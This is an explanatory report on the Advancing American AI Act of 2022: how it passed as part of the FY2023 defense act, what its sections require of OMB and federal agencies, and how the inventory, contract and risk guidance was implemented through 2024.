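# The Advancing American AI Act of 2022: Its Sponsors, Its Requirements and How Federal Agencies Carried It Out

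## From a 2021 Senate bill to the defense act of December 2022

The Advancing American AI Act (the Act) is a United States law on how federal agencies buy, use and disclose artificial intelligence. It does not regulate the AI that companies sell to the public. Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, wrote it, and President Biden signed it on 23 December 2022. It makes up sections 7221 to 7228 of the annual defense policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2023 (Public Law 117-263). Although it is part of a defense law, most of its duties fall on civilian agencies. Several of the main duties expire in December 2027.

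The Act works almost entirely through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to federal agencies. Congress tells OMB what its instructions must cover, and OMB then writes to the agency heads. When a commenter doubted that OMB could make agencies stop using AI that broke its risk rules, OMB (2024) answered that its authority came from the Act and the earlier AI in Government Act of 2020.

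In the Senate, the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (the Homeland Security committee) oversees all this. Its governmental affairs role covers how the government is run, including what agencies buy and how they handle records. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the committee is permanent because federal management constantly needs to be held to account.

### What the government had already asked for

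Peters and Portman were adding to instructions only months old. The AI in Government Act of 2020 began as a House bill, H.R. 2575, to authorize an AI Center of Excellence inside the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing and property agency. Representative Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, moved its passage on 14 September 2020, according to the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020). Congress then added the measure to the government funding law of 27 December 2020. The act's central provision, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Guidance for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave OMB 270 days, until late September 2021, to send every agency head a memorandum to inform policies on acquiring and using AI.

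President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, on 3 December 2020, three weeks before the funding law. The order presents AI as a way for agencies to improve their operations and cut costs, sets principles for its use, and requires agencies to compile inventories, or lists, of their AI use cases. A use case is one application of AI to one agency task. A later president can revoke an executive order, so the Act could make the inventories more durable by creating a duty to keep them, for at least a few years, that only Congress could remove.

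The third influence was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. The Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills* describes the Commission's task as finding ways to advance AI and improve the government's use of it. The Commission published its final report on 1 March 2021, about seven weeks before Peters introduced his bill. It also produced recommended practices, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of AI*, which it updated that April. The enacted text, as GovInfo reproduces it, names all three influences. OMB must consider the Commission's practices and the principles of the 2020 order when it develops the guidance that the 2020 law requires.

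### Peters, Portman and their other AI bills

Peters chaired the Homeland Security committee in 2021 and 2022, and Portman was its ranking member, the senior senator of the minority party. Portman and Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, had founded the Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus. When they announced bills based on the Commission's final report, Portman said that Congress had wanted ideas for keeping the United States ahead in AI and that the Commission "has delivered."

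The committee's press office traced the partnership with Peters to the 2020 funding law, crediting a "Portman-Peters provision" with giving agencies guidance and resources for AI. In July 2021 the two senators introduced the AI Training Act. It requires OMB to create and regularly update a training program for the federal employees who buy and manage AI, a need the Commission had also raised. In the Homeland Security committee's *Peters and Portman Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Help Improve Federal Workforce’s Understanding*, Peters spoke first of ethics and American values, while Portman wanted purchasing staff who could tell whether they were buying the right system. Portman spoke more bluntly a year later, in the committee's *Peters and Portman Bill to Help Improve Federal Workforce’s Understanding*: "we need to know that the AI we buy actually works". Both announcements also presented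 the training as a way to keep up with China.

The Training Act went through Congress as a free-standing bill, which makes it a useful comparison for what came next. The Lobby News' *AI Training Act* (2021) dates its passage to 18 December 2021 in the Senate and 29 September 2022 in the House, and the president's signature to 17 October 2022. Although the bill was narrow and had no visible opposition, it took almost fifteen months from introduction to signature. Peters was unusually good at getting bills enacted. His office counted 19 bills that he wrote and saw signed in those two years, the most for any senator in over four decades, Michigan Business Network reported.

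Portman left the Senate in January 2023, so his legislative record on AI ends with the Act. In 2024, Peters and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a follow-up bill that would require agencies to assess the risks of AI before buying it. The committee's *Peters and Tillis Introduce Bipartisan Bill* refers to a "pressing need to set standards and safeguards".

### The GOOD AI Act and contractors' databases

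A different bill, S. 3035, the Government Ownership and Oversight of Data in Artificial Intelligence Act, or GOOD AI Act, best explains the Act's concern with contracts. Peters introduced it on 21 October 2021 with Portman as cosponsor. The Homeland Security committee's report on the bill, *GOOD AI Act of 2021* (2022), points to accounts of contractors who took data they handled for federal agencies and stored it in their own databases. The footnote cites a January 2020 *New York Times* story about Clearview AI, which matches faces against a huge collection of photographs gathered from the web. An agency that gives such a company a photograph, or any other personal record, may lose control of where it ends up. The committee observed that cybersecurity contracts had technology-specific clauses to protect government data, but AI contracts generally did not.

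The senators made the accusation more strongly in public. According to the committee's *Portman, Peters Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans’ Privacy*, AI companies working for federal law enforcement had misused information they collected, and some agencies had failed to make contractors handle facial recognition data properly. Nextgov's *Bill Would Block Contractors from Selling Data Harvested with AI Tools* led with the bill's ban on selling the data to third parties.

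Under the bill, OMB would set up an Artificial Intelligence Hygiene Working Group, with members from interagency councils. "Hygiene" here means routine good practice, as in "cyber hygiene." The group would draw up contract requirements, and OMB would put them into effect. The requirements would have to secure AI systems against misuse, unauthorized alteration and breakdown, protect privacy and civil liberties, and address who owns and safeguards the data. OMB and the group could set stricter or looser versions for different levels of risk, and would have to update the requirements every two years.

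The announcement promised to make clear that the government is the ultimate owner of the information. But according to the committee, the amended bill it approved required contract terms "addressing the ownership and security of data", which leaves OMB to decide what the terms should be.

Each of these duties had an expiry date. The briefings to Congress and the requirement to update the contract terms would both end ten years after enactment. A separate instruction for OMB to consider the Commission's recommendations and Executive Order 13960 in its guidance would last four years.

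The committee considered the bill on 3 November 2021 and approved it by voice vote, together with other measures. Twelve of the fourteen members were present, but a voice vote does not record how each member voted. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost less than $500,000 from 2022 to 2026. That estimate covers OMB's work in publishing guidance and reporting to Congress, but not what new contract terms might cost agencies or their suppliers.

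Peters filed the report on 28 February 2022. OMB's deadline under the 2020 law had passed five months earlier, and the committee still found "little guidance for agencies on appropriate acquisition and use of AI". The Congress Docket's *GOOD AI Act of 2021* (2021) lists nothing after that date, and S. 3035 never had its own vote on the Senate floor. But much of the bill survived in section 7224 of the Act, which has the same heading as the bill's main section, "Principles and policies for use of artificial intelligence in government". The section also includes the instruction about the Commission and the executive order, and a version of the contract requirements. The Act reduced the bill's ten years to five.

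The report's front page also lists committee staff. For the majority, it lists David Weinberg as staff director, Zachary Schram as chief counsel and Michelle Benecke as senior counsel. For Portman's side, it lists Pamela Thiessen as minority staff director, Andrew Dockham as minority chief counsel and deputy staff director, and Sam Mulopulos as a professional staff member. This list does not show who drafted which clause, and people with titles like staff director are responsible for all of a committee's work. Mulopulos has a firmer link to AI because the Wilson Center's *Sam Mulopulos* describes him as Portman's primary adviser on trade and technology, who also handled the AI Caucus for him.

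### S. 1353 and its first vehicle

The Act started as S. 1353, which Peters introduced on 22 April 2021, six months before the GOOD AI Act. The summary in Bill Sponsor's *Advancing American AI Act* (2021) shows that the bill already contained much of the final law. OMB would keep refining its AI guidance and tell agencies how to make information about their AI public. Procurement officials would develop a process to ensure that AI contracts protected privacy, and the Department of Homeland Security would revise its approval procedures to give full weight to civil rights and civil liberties. OMB would also identify at least five new use cases that cut across agencies, compared with four in the enacted law.

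The Homeland Security committee approved the bill for consideration by the full Senate on 12 May 2021, less than three weeks after its introduction. The committee's written report explaining the bill followed nineteen months later.

Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was assembling the US Innovation and Competition Act, a large package on technology and rivalry with China, and the Advancing American AI Act became one section of it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group in Washington, reviewed the package on 28 May in *Schumer Bill Would Dramatically Increase AI Funding* (2021). EPIC granted that the AI section would "incrementally improve" the transparency and accountability of government AI, but pointed out that agencies would have to publish their inventories only when "practicable". It added that the bill set no binding limits on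 how agencies could use AI and gave little protection to people harmed by government systems. EPIC had already urged the Commission to recommend such limits, and it noted that much of the bill followed the Commission's recommendations.

The criticism also applies to the enacted law, which requires guidance, contract terms and disclosure but does not forbid any particular use of AI. Whether that is a defect depends on how much one expects from disclosure. An inventory does not by itself stop an agency from using AI, but Congress and groups like EPIC need one to find out which uses to object to.

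Peters presented the matter differently when the Senate passed the package in June 2021. The committee's *Peters Provisions to Strengthen National Security and American Competitiveness Pass Senate* listed his AI provision under competition with China and praised public-private partnerships, but did not mention inventories. The House never accepted the whole package. The narrower CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which grew out of it, did not include the Advancing American AI Act, so Peters and Portman needed another bill to carry it.

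### Into the defense act

The NDAA was the obvious one because Congress passes it every year. 2022 was the 62nd year in a row, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2023 National Defense Authorization Act*. Few other bills are so certain to reach the president, so members attach measures to it that would otherwise never get floor time. The Foundation for Middle East Peace, which tracks legislation on the region, called the fiscal 2023 NDAA "actually an omnibus bill" in its guide. One of the bill's 11 divisions deals with water resources and another with the Coast Guard. The Advancing American AI Act is in Division G, "Homeland Security".

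Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had earlier worked at the Pentagon's AI center, also gave DefenseScoop a substantive reason for putting the Act in the defense bill. The Defense Department had already done a great deal on AI ethics and kept a list of its AI projects at Congress's request, and he thought Congress now wanted the same from other agencies. That may well explain why the defense committees were comfortable with the text. It is less helpful in explaining why the senators chose the defense bill, since they had tried a quite different bill the year before and the Act's inventory requirement does not apply to the Defense Department.

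Portman and Peters submitted the bill as an NDAA amendment in the autumn of 2022, according to Defense One's *AI Tops Proposed Tech Amendments for the 2023 NDAA* (2022). The article credits the amendment with creating "AI data libraries", which seems to be a mix-up with the similarly named Advancing American AI Innovation Act, a bill Portman wrote with Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat. The Office of Senator Jacky Rosen's *Rosen, Portman Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Strengthen America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* explains that the Innovation Act set up a pilot program of data libraries for companies that develop AI for the Pentagon. That act had become law a year earlier, in the NDAA for fiscal year 2022.

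Negotiators released the 4,408-page agreed text of the defense act late on Tuesday 6 December. To save time, they put it into H.R. 7776, a bill from the House transportation committee that both chambers had already passed in different versions. The House approved the new contents on Thursday 8 December under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The Congressional Record's *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022) shows twenty minutes of debate for each side on the whole act. The Senate passed it on 15 December by 83 votes to 11, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Reed, Inhofe Praise Senate Passage of the Fiscal Year 2023 National Defense*.

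On 19 December, four days after that vote and four days before Biden signed, Peters filed the written report on S. 1353. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar the same day and stayed there. LegiScan's *Advancing American AI Act* (2021) therefore lists it as having "died in chamber", while the Congress Docket's *Advancing American AI Act* (2021) marks it as incorporated in H.R. 7776. Both are correct, but a reader who checks only the first could conclude that the Act never passed. The report, S. Rept. 117-270, is seven pages long, according to the catalogue entry for the Homeland Security committee's *Advancing American AI Act* (2023). Courts and agencies often use committee reports to determine what Congress meant by a law. No senator could have relied on the filed version of this one when voting, which weakens it as evidence of what the Senate intended.

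## What the Act requires, section by section

The Act assigns duties to OMB and the Department of Homeland Security, and section 7227 amends older purchasing laws. The table converts the statute's time periods into calendar dates, counting from the signing on 23 December 2022. The full text is in *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

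| Section | Who must act | Duty or power | Deadline | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7224(a) | OMB | Consider certain principles and advice when writing AI guidance | None of its own | None |
| 7224(b) | Homeland Security | Issue policies on buying and using AI; report staffing and funding needs | 21 June 2023 | None |
| 7224(c) | Homeland Security's inspector general | Identify the AI training and investments the office needs | 21 June 2023 | None |
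| 7224(d) | OMB | Develop "an initial means" of protecting rights and data in AI contracts | 23 December 2023; first update by 23 December 2024 | 23 December 2027 |
| 7225 | OMB, then agency heads | Require and maintain inventories of AI use cases | 21 February 2023, for OMB's instruction | After five years |
| 7226(a) | OMB | Identify four new use cases | 19 September 2023 | 23 December 2027 |
| 7226(b) | OMB and agencies | Start four pilots, then give each a set of technical features | 23 December 2023 to start; 23 December 2025 for the features | 23 December 2027 |
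| 7227(a) | Agencies in an existing pilot program | May buy innovative commercial products up to a higher ceiling | None | 2027 |
| 7227(b) | Homeland Security | May use flexible research and prototype agreements | None | 30 September 2024 |

The Act uses the definition of "agency" in the Paperwork Reduction Act, which covers nearly the whole executive branch, including independent regulators and government corporations, but not Congress or the courts.

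### Guidance and contracts

Section 7224(a) only lists what OMB must consider when it writes the guidance that the AI in Government Act of 2020 had already ordered. OMB must consider the Commission's practices, the 2020 executive order, and input from the General Services Administration, interagency councils, civil liberties experts, academics and industry. Congress set no new deadline and did not require OMB to follow any of the advice.

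The Act gave the Department of Homeland Security more direct orders. Within 180 days, the secretary had to issue policies that gave "full consideration" to the effects of AI on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and to security against misuse. The department's privacy and civil rights officers had to help, and to tell Congress what extra staff or money the work would take. The department's inspector general also had 180 days to determine what training the office's employees needed to understand and audit AI. Congress also asked how the inspector general was using AI, including how the office guarded against bias in choosing whom to audit or investigate.

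Section 7224(d) is what remains of the GOOD AI Act's main proposal. It gave OMB a year to "develop an initial means" of ensuring that AI contracts follow its guidance and address privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The contracts must also address who owns and secures data that contractors or subcontractors handle for the government, and include considerations for protecting training data and algorithms against tampering. Congress did not define "means", so OMB could choose a memorandum, a standard contract clause or something else.

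Congress softened the wording before it became law. The U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Hygiene Working Group, and for other purposes* (2022) prints the GOOD AI Act both as Peters introduced it and as the committee amended it. Both versions gave OMB a year to "implement a means". The Act gives OMB a year to develop one but sets no deadline for implementing it, though a later clause refers to when OMB "first implements" it. Peters's original bill had contracts "include requirements" for securing AI components. The committee changed this to "address requirements", and the Act changed "requirements" to "considerations". Congress also brought forward the provision's expiry date and dropped the order to set up a formal working group within 45 days, though OMB must still consult one.

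One change instead broadened the law's coverage. The GOOD AI Act's definition of an AI system excluded any "common or commercial product" with AI embedded in it. Read literally, that could have excluded much of the software agencies buy, including specialized products that only a few agencies use. The Act excludes only a "common commercial product", so a product must be both common and commercial to be excluded.

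The Act also changed who is responsible for the contract terms. S. 1353 as introduced gave this duty to the Office of Federal Procurement Policy and the Chief Acquisition Officers Council, a body of senior purchasing officials, according to Bill Sponsor. The procurement office is part of OMB, so the change is smaller than it looks, but it put the contract terms under the same official who issues the AI guidance they have to match.

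OMB must update its approach at least every two years. It must also brief three congressional committees, quarterly until it first implements the approach and annually after that.

### Inventories and exclusions

Section 7225 gave OMB 60 days to require each agency head to prepare and maintain an inventory of the agency's current and planned AI use cases. Congress let OMB decide when agencies had to finish their inventories and how they should publish them.

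Agencies must share their inventories with one another and make them public "to the extent practicable", subject to laws and policies that protect privacy and sensitive law enforcement or national security information. These qualifications, which EPIC had criticized in the 2021 version, apply only to sharing and publication, so an agency with a good reason to keep a use case secret must still record it internally.

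The inventory requirement's expiry date is less certain than those of the contract and pilot provisions, which end five years after enactment. OMB must require inventories within 60 days of enactment "and continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". The duty ends in December 2027 if the five years start at enactment, or in February 2028 if they start at the end of the 60 days.

Congress also encouraged, but did not require, OMB to find a host for a single online directory of all the inventories. The directory would serve the public and companies hoping to sell to the government, and would help agencies find AI uses they have in common.

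The Act contains three exclusions. The Defense Department is exempt from section 7225 but not from the rest of the Act. Section 7228 exempts every element of the intelligence community from the whole Act. That community includes offices inside civilian departments, such as Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, as well as separate agencies like the CIA. The Act's definition of "artificial intelligence system" also excludes common commercial products, giving a word processor and a map navigation system as examples of those products.

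### Which uses must an agency list?

For example, a benefits agency that uses a model to separate simple disability claims from those that need a closer look must list the model in its AI inventory, even if it bought the model or a human makes the final decision. It must also list the model if it only plans to start using it next year. It can leave some details out of the public version, such as the signs of fraud the model looks for, if law or policy protects them.

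The same agency's staff write letters in a word processor that uses AI to suggest the next few words. The definitions suggest that this feature is exempt, and Congress probably intended that, since listing every autocomplete feature would make the claims model hard to find. But section 7225 never uses the term "artificial intelligence system". It refers to "artificial intelligence use cases", which the Act does not define, so the exclusion does not strictly apply to the inventory. OMB has to settle the question in its instructions. A general-purpose chatbot is even harder to classify, because the product may be common, but an employee who uses it to summarize disability claims is doing something much closer to the first example.

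If the Defense Department uses the claims model to sort medical claims from military families, the Act does not require the department to list it. The Department of Veterans Affairs, a separate department, would have to list the same model. If the Defense Department buys the model from a company, OMB's contract duty under section 7224(d) still covers the purchase, because that section has no defense exemption. If an intelligence agency buys it, no part of the Act applies.

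### Four pilot projects

Section 7226, the longest and most technical part of the Act, required OMB to identify four new uses of AI that link "siloed" data, meaning data that separate offices or agencies hold in unconnected systems. These pilots were meant to use commercial AI that agencies could add without replacing their old systems, and that would take little staff or training to build.

At least one pilot had to address supply chains and logistics. The Act suggests predicting demand for food or medical supplies, or preparing deliveries for disasters. At least one other had to fall in a broader category that includes workforce training, checking compliance with grant rules, and finding fraud and improper payments. Congress seems to have been especially concerned with payments, since it told OMB to work with the Treasury bureau that sends federal payments, the council of inspectors general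 and the committee that oversaw pandemic spending.

Agencies running a pilot must evaluate its risks and write a plan to reduce them. The plan must consider whether the system might perform differently than expected, whether its training data are good and relevant, and how the agency tests and modifies the system. The plan must also cover manipulation and misuse, including using the system on data very different from its training data. For example, a model trained on claims from one state might do badly with claims from another.

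Because the pilots combine data about people, Congress also required privacy-preserving techniques "when feasible", and gave three examples. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that nobody can work out much about any one person. Federated learning lets agencies train a shared model, each on its own data, without handing that data over. Secure multiparty computation lets agencies calculate a joint result while keeping their inputs secret from one another.

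Within three years of enactment, each pilot had to have an AI capability with six features. It should:

- clean and combine data with little manual work;
- take in new data automatically and update its models in near real time, as far as possible;
- organize data so that officials can visualize and analyze it;
- adapt to several applications and to changing conditions;
- help agencies share knowledge and collaborate;
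- protect personal information and preserve the government's intellectual property rights in the data and output.

This was a lot to ask of four projects that were supposed to need little staff. The enacted text sets the deadline at three years. *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023* (2022), which Stanford's AI institute (HAI) wrote before Biden signed the law, gives it as four. OMB also had to brief Congress on the pilots within the first year and annually for four more years.

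### Purchasing powers and their expiry dates

Section 7227 gives agencies optional powers that are not limited to AI. Its first part amends a pilot program for buying innovative commercial products and services, which was set up under the NDAA for fiscal year 2017. It raises the ceiling from $10 million to $25 million and moves the program's final year from 2022 to 2027. "Innovative" covers any new technology, process or method, and any new application of an existing one, so an established AI tool could qualify if an agency found a new use for it.

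The second part renews Homeland Security's authority to use "other transactions", which are agreements for research and prototypes that are exempt from many federal procurement laws. According to LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB1692*, the department may use them when a contract, grant or cooperative agreement is not feasible or appropriate. They can attract companies that do not normally work for the government and would rather avoid its purchasing rules.

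Congress has kept this authority temporary since creating it in 2002. The notes in govinfo's *Domestic Security* list many extensions, mostly for a year at a time. From 2018 to 2022, Congress left the expiry date in the statute as 30 September 2017 and used spending laws to substitute a later one each year. The Act replaced the old date with 30 September 2024.

The House tried to extend the authority again just before it expired. The *Producing Advanced Technologies for Homeland Security Act*, or PATHS Act, would have extended it to September 2027 and required notice to Congress within 72 hours when the department used it for AI. The House passed the bill on 23 September 2024, a week before the expiry, according to The Lobby News' *PATHS Act*, but the Senate never did. The House passed a new version on 11 March 2025, according to AIP's *Producing Advanced Technologies for Homeland Security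 (PATHS) Act*. This version would extend the authority to September 2028. In mid-2026 it was still with the Senate's Homeland Security committee, according to PolicySoup's *PATHS Act*.

The authority therefore appears to have lapsed. PolicyRisk's *Research and Development Projects*, a copy of the section from April 2026, still has the 2024 date, but it does not incorporate the defense act of December 2025, which could have extended the authority. The other likely place for an extension was the yearly spending law. In *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026), William Painter of the Congressional Research Service describes nine new general provisions in Homeland Security's 2026 spending law, and none of them is an extension. One clause in the statute makes an exception to the 2024 date if the secretary has issued guidance and trained the staff who use the authority. But the section's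 opening words set the same date with no exception, and the House probably would not have passed two bills to extend a power that was continuing anyway.

The last part of section 7227 encourages the General Services Administration to try out commercial software for spotting risks in federal supply chains.

### Chief AI officers, penalties and money

Section 7227 is about purchasing, and the risk plans in section 7226 are only for the four pilots. AI Law Wiki's *Advancing American AI Act* wrongly says that section 7227 requires each agency to appoint a "chief AI officer" and that section 7226 requires agencies to adopt AI risk management in general. The chief AI officer posts came from the Biden administration's later instructions, and that phrase does not appear in the Act.

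The Act did not put this arrangement into law, and members of Congress have since tried to do so. AGORA's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024) summarizes Peters and Tillis's 2024 bill, which would have established a council of chief AI officers but expired when that Congress ended. In April 2026 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which would establish both the officers and their council in statute.

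The Act did not invent the inventory either, since Executive Order 13960 already required one.

The Act also sets no penalty for an agency that misses a deadline or leaves a use case off its list. It gives people no right to sue if an agency uses AI on them without disclosing it. Congress can ask questions at the briefings, and OMB can press agencies through its ordinary control over their management and budgets, but OMB itself has the most deadlines to meet. The Act provides no money for the work it requires. Homeland Security's officers could report what they needed, while OMB and the other agencies had to pay for the inventories and the four pilots from their existing budgets.

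## First implementation, 2023 to January 2025

A year after Biden signed the Act, OMB had still not told agencies how to buy and use AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported this on 12 December 2023 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). GAO reviewed 23 of the 24 large agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, leaving out the Defense Department because GAO had recently published other reports on that department's AI. It compared each agency's fiscal year 2022 inventory with the official instructions and checked whether the agency had met other AI requirements in laws, executive orders and OMB guidance.

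Twenty of the agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned use cases, and three reported none. NASA and the Department of Commerce listed the most. Agencies were using AI in only about 200 of these cases. Five agencies gave complete information on every use case. The other fifteen left out required details, such as how far along a project was, or got some of them wrong. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and 15 of those agencies needed to fix their inventories.

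These numbers are only a baseline for the Act, because fiscal year 2022 ended almost three months before it became law and agencies had compiled the inventories under Executive Order 13960. Smaller agencies may have been doing worse. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, cites 2023 research that found nearly half of federal agencies had not published a required inventory, although they demonstrably used machine learning. GAO looked only at large agencies, which probably explains part of the difference.

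Two of GAO's recommendations were for OMB. OMB agreed with the first, to issue the overdue guidance. It rejected the second, to publish a roadmap with dates for its AI policies, because it thought Executive Order 14110 had made the roadmap unnecessary. President Biden had issued that order on AI in October 2023, after GAO sent OMB a draft of the audit, and it gave OMB a list of tasks and deadlines. Agencies still had to wait until the following spring for the guidance itself. GAO accepted OMB's argument about the roadmap and closed the recommendation in July 2024.

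### The March 2024 memorandum on using AI

OMB published a draft memorandum on 1 November 2023. Its director, Shalanda Young, issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 28 March 2024. In this memorandum, numbered M-24-10, she cited the AI in Government Act of 2020, Executive Order 14110 and three parts of the Advancing American AI Act: section 7224(a) on the content of OMB's guidance, section 7225 on inventories, and one clause of section 7224(d) on contracts.

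The guidance that Congress had ordered in 2020 was thirty months late. OMB's instruction on inventories, due on 21 February 2023, was thirteen months late if M-24-10 counts as the first one under the Act. The second delay did less harm than it might have because agencies were still making inventories under the 2020 executive order. The Federal Chief Information Officers Council, an interagency body, updated the instructions for those inventories in 2023, but their title referred only to that order.

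The Act immediately widened the range of agencies that had to comply. Executive Orders 13960 and 14110 both left out independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Act and the 2020 law define "agency" more broadly, so Young could apply the memorandum to those regulators too.

Every agency had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer, as Executive Order 14110 required. An agency could give the job to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person knew enough about AI. Large agencies also had to set up an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary, that met at least twice a year. Within 180 days, each agency had to publish a plan for complying with the memorandum or declare that it did not use AI and did not expect to.

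The most demanding part of M-24-10 covers two kinds of AI. "Rights-impacting" AI is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect a person's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. "Safety-impacting" AI can significantly affect human life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Young attached long lists of uses that agencies had to presume belonged to either group. The lists include controlling dams and electrical grids, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding who is eligible for government benefits. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put minimum safeguards in place for these uses or stop using the AI.

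The Department of Veterans Affairs' REACH VET program shows what the safeguards involve. According to Langevin, the program uses health records to predict which veterans are at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them, and its model explicitly includes race. Suicide risk assessment is on both of Young's lists. The department would therefore have to write an impact assessment covering the model's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data quality. It would also have to test the model in realistic conditions and have someone who had not helped develop it review the results.

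Because the model affects rights as well as safety, the department would also have to check whether it performed worse for some racial groups, correct any harmful disparities and seek the views of the people affected. If the model led to an adverse decision about a veteran, the department would generally have to notify the veteran and, where practicable, offer an appeal to a human. It would also have to let patients opt out where practicable. It would then have to keep monitoring the model and review it at least once a year.

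Agencies had several ways around these rules. A chief AI officer could find that a listed use did not meet the definition, or could waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Either decision required a written risk assessment and a report to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary where the law allowed. OMB could also extend the deadline once, by up to a year. The weak point was that the same officer promoted AI within the agency and decided when to waive its safeguards.

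The Act contains none of these safeguards. They partly supplied the binding limits that EPIC had found missing in 2021, but they did not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems.

The inventory rules followed the Act more closely. Young required agencies to update their inventories at least once a year, send them to OMB and post a public version. From 2024, they also had to mark which uses affected rights or safety and describe how they were managing the risks. The Defense Department did not have to list individual uses, in line with its exemption in the Act, but it had to publish totals, including how many uses affected rights or safety and whether those uses complied with the safeguards. Other agencies had to do the same for uses they could not disclose individually.

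Under M-24-10, the inventories also began to serve as public notice of AI that affected rights or safety, so the entries for those systems had to explain in plain language what the systems did. A person who learned that an agency had used AI in their case could then, at least in principle, look the system up.

In May 2024, GAO found that OMB had met most of its recommendation on guidance but still had not given agencies a template for their compliance plans, which the 2020 law required.

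### The September 2024 memorandum on buying AI

In M-24-10, Young offered only recommendations on procurement and wrote that OMB would develop the "initial means" of controlling AI contracts that section 7224(d) requires, though the deadline had passed three months earlier. She signed the second memorandum, M-24-18, on 24 September 2024, nine months after the deadline. The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) announced it on 3 October.

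*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024) states that it is the "initial means" the Act required. OMB chose to tell agencies what their contracts should cover rather than write a standard clause for them to copy. It planned to work with the council that writes federal purchasing regulations to decide whether agencies needed anything more.

Young first had to decide which products the contract rules covered, since the Act excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it. She told agencies to consider whether a product is widely available to the public or has been specialized or customized for government, and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. An ordinary word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would probably be exempt, but it would probably be covered if an agency ordered a customized version or used it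 mainly for its AI. This is a sensible reading of the exclusion, but Young wrote it for contracts. In M-24-10 she had left the exact scope of the inventories to separate instructions.

Data ownership had been the main concern of the GOOD AI Act. M-24-18 required contracts to set out which intellectual property belonged to the government and which to the contractor, and how the supplier would comply with federal policies on collecting, keeping and using data. It listed more specific protections as best practices, including that a supplier should keep agency information only when the contract reasonably requires it. Contracts should also permanently bar suppliers from using an agency's data, or the results the AI produces from it, to train commercial AI without the agency's consent. This restriction is close to what Peters and Portman had wanted, but an agency that left it out of a contract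 would not clearly be breaking a rule.

Agencies had to involve their senior privacy officials from the planning stage. They were told to avoid biometric systems, including facial recognition, that relied on unlawfully collected data, and to have suppliers submit facial recognition systems to government testing where practicable.

The competition rules have less to do with the text of the Act. Their main aim was to prevent "vendor lock-in", where the cost of moving data or retraining staff keeps an agency from leaving a supplier. Where relevant and practicable, contracts had to require suppliers to train agency staff, hand over data and models in a reusable form, and disclose prices over the whole life of the system. Suppliers also had to agree not to charge agencies for taking their data elsewhere.

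Contracts for AI that affected rights or safety had to meet further conditions. Agencies needed either enough access to test the system in realistic conditions or detailed results from the supplier's own tests. They had to use their own data for independent evaluations and, as far as practicable, keep those data from the supplier. A contract could not stop an agency from publishing its test results. As far as practicable, suppliers had to report serious AI incidents within 72 hours or on a schedule that matched the incident's severity.

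Agencies had until 1 November 2024, 29 days after the White House announcement, to find every contract supporting an AI use that affected rights or safety. They had another month to make those contracts comply. For all other AI, the rules applied only to solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memorandum, and to contract renewals from then on. That period ended in late March 2025, two months after Biden left office, and OMB replaced M-24-18 in April. Most AI purchases therefore came under the first version of the Act's contract rules for a few weeks at most.

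Even with more time, agencies might have found the rules hard to apply. Langevin writes that her organization, the Federation of American Scientists, had found agencies and suppliers struggling to reconcile the growing amount of AI guidance with ordinary purchasing regulations. They were especially unsure at what stage of a purchase to assess its risks.

### The inventories for 2023 and 2024

The inventories began to reflect the new requirements in 2024. That August, the Chief Information Officers Council issued instructions asking agencies to assign each use case to a topic area and to one of five stages, from "initiated" to "retired".

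Peters and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO to examine how agencies were using generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. GAO's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the best comparison of the two years because it used the inventories that 11 agencies had sent to OMB, and GAO confirmed with those agencies which uses were generative.

| Use cases at 11 agencies | 2023 | 2024 |
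|---|---|---|
| All AI | 571 | 1,110 |
| Generative AI | 32 | 282 |

Not all of this increase reflects growth in the use of AI. GAO had told many agencies to improve their inventories, and better reporting could have raised some agencies' totals. The 2024 instructions also clarified which research and development projects to count, and officials at NASA and the Department of Energy told GAO that this lowered their totals. Without that change, the overall increase might have been larger. The ninefold rise in generative AI is harder to attribute to changes in reporting. Seven of the 11 agencies reported some in 2023, and all but NASA did in 2024.

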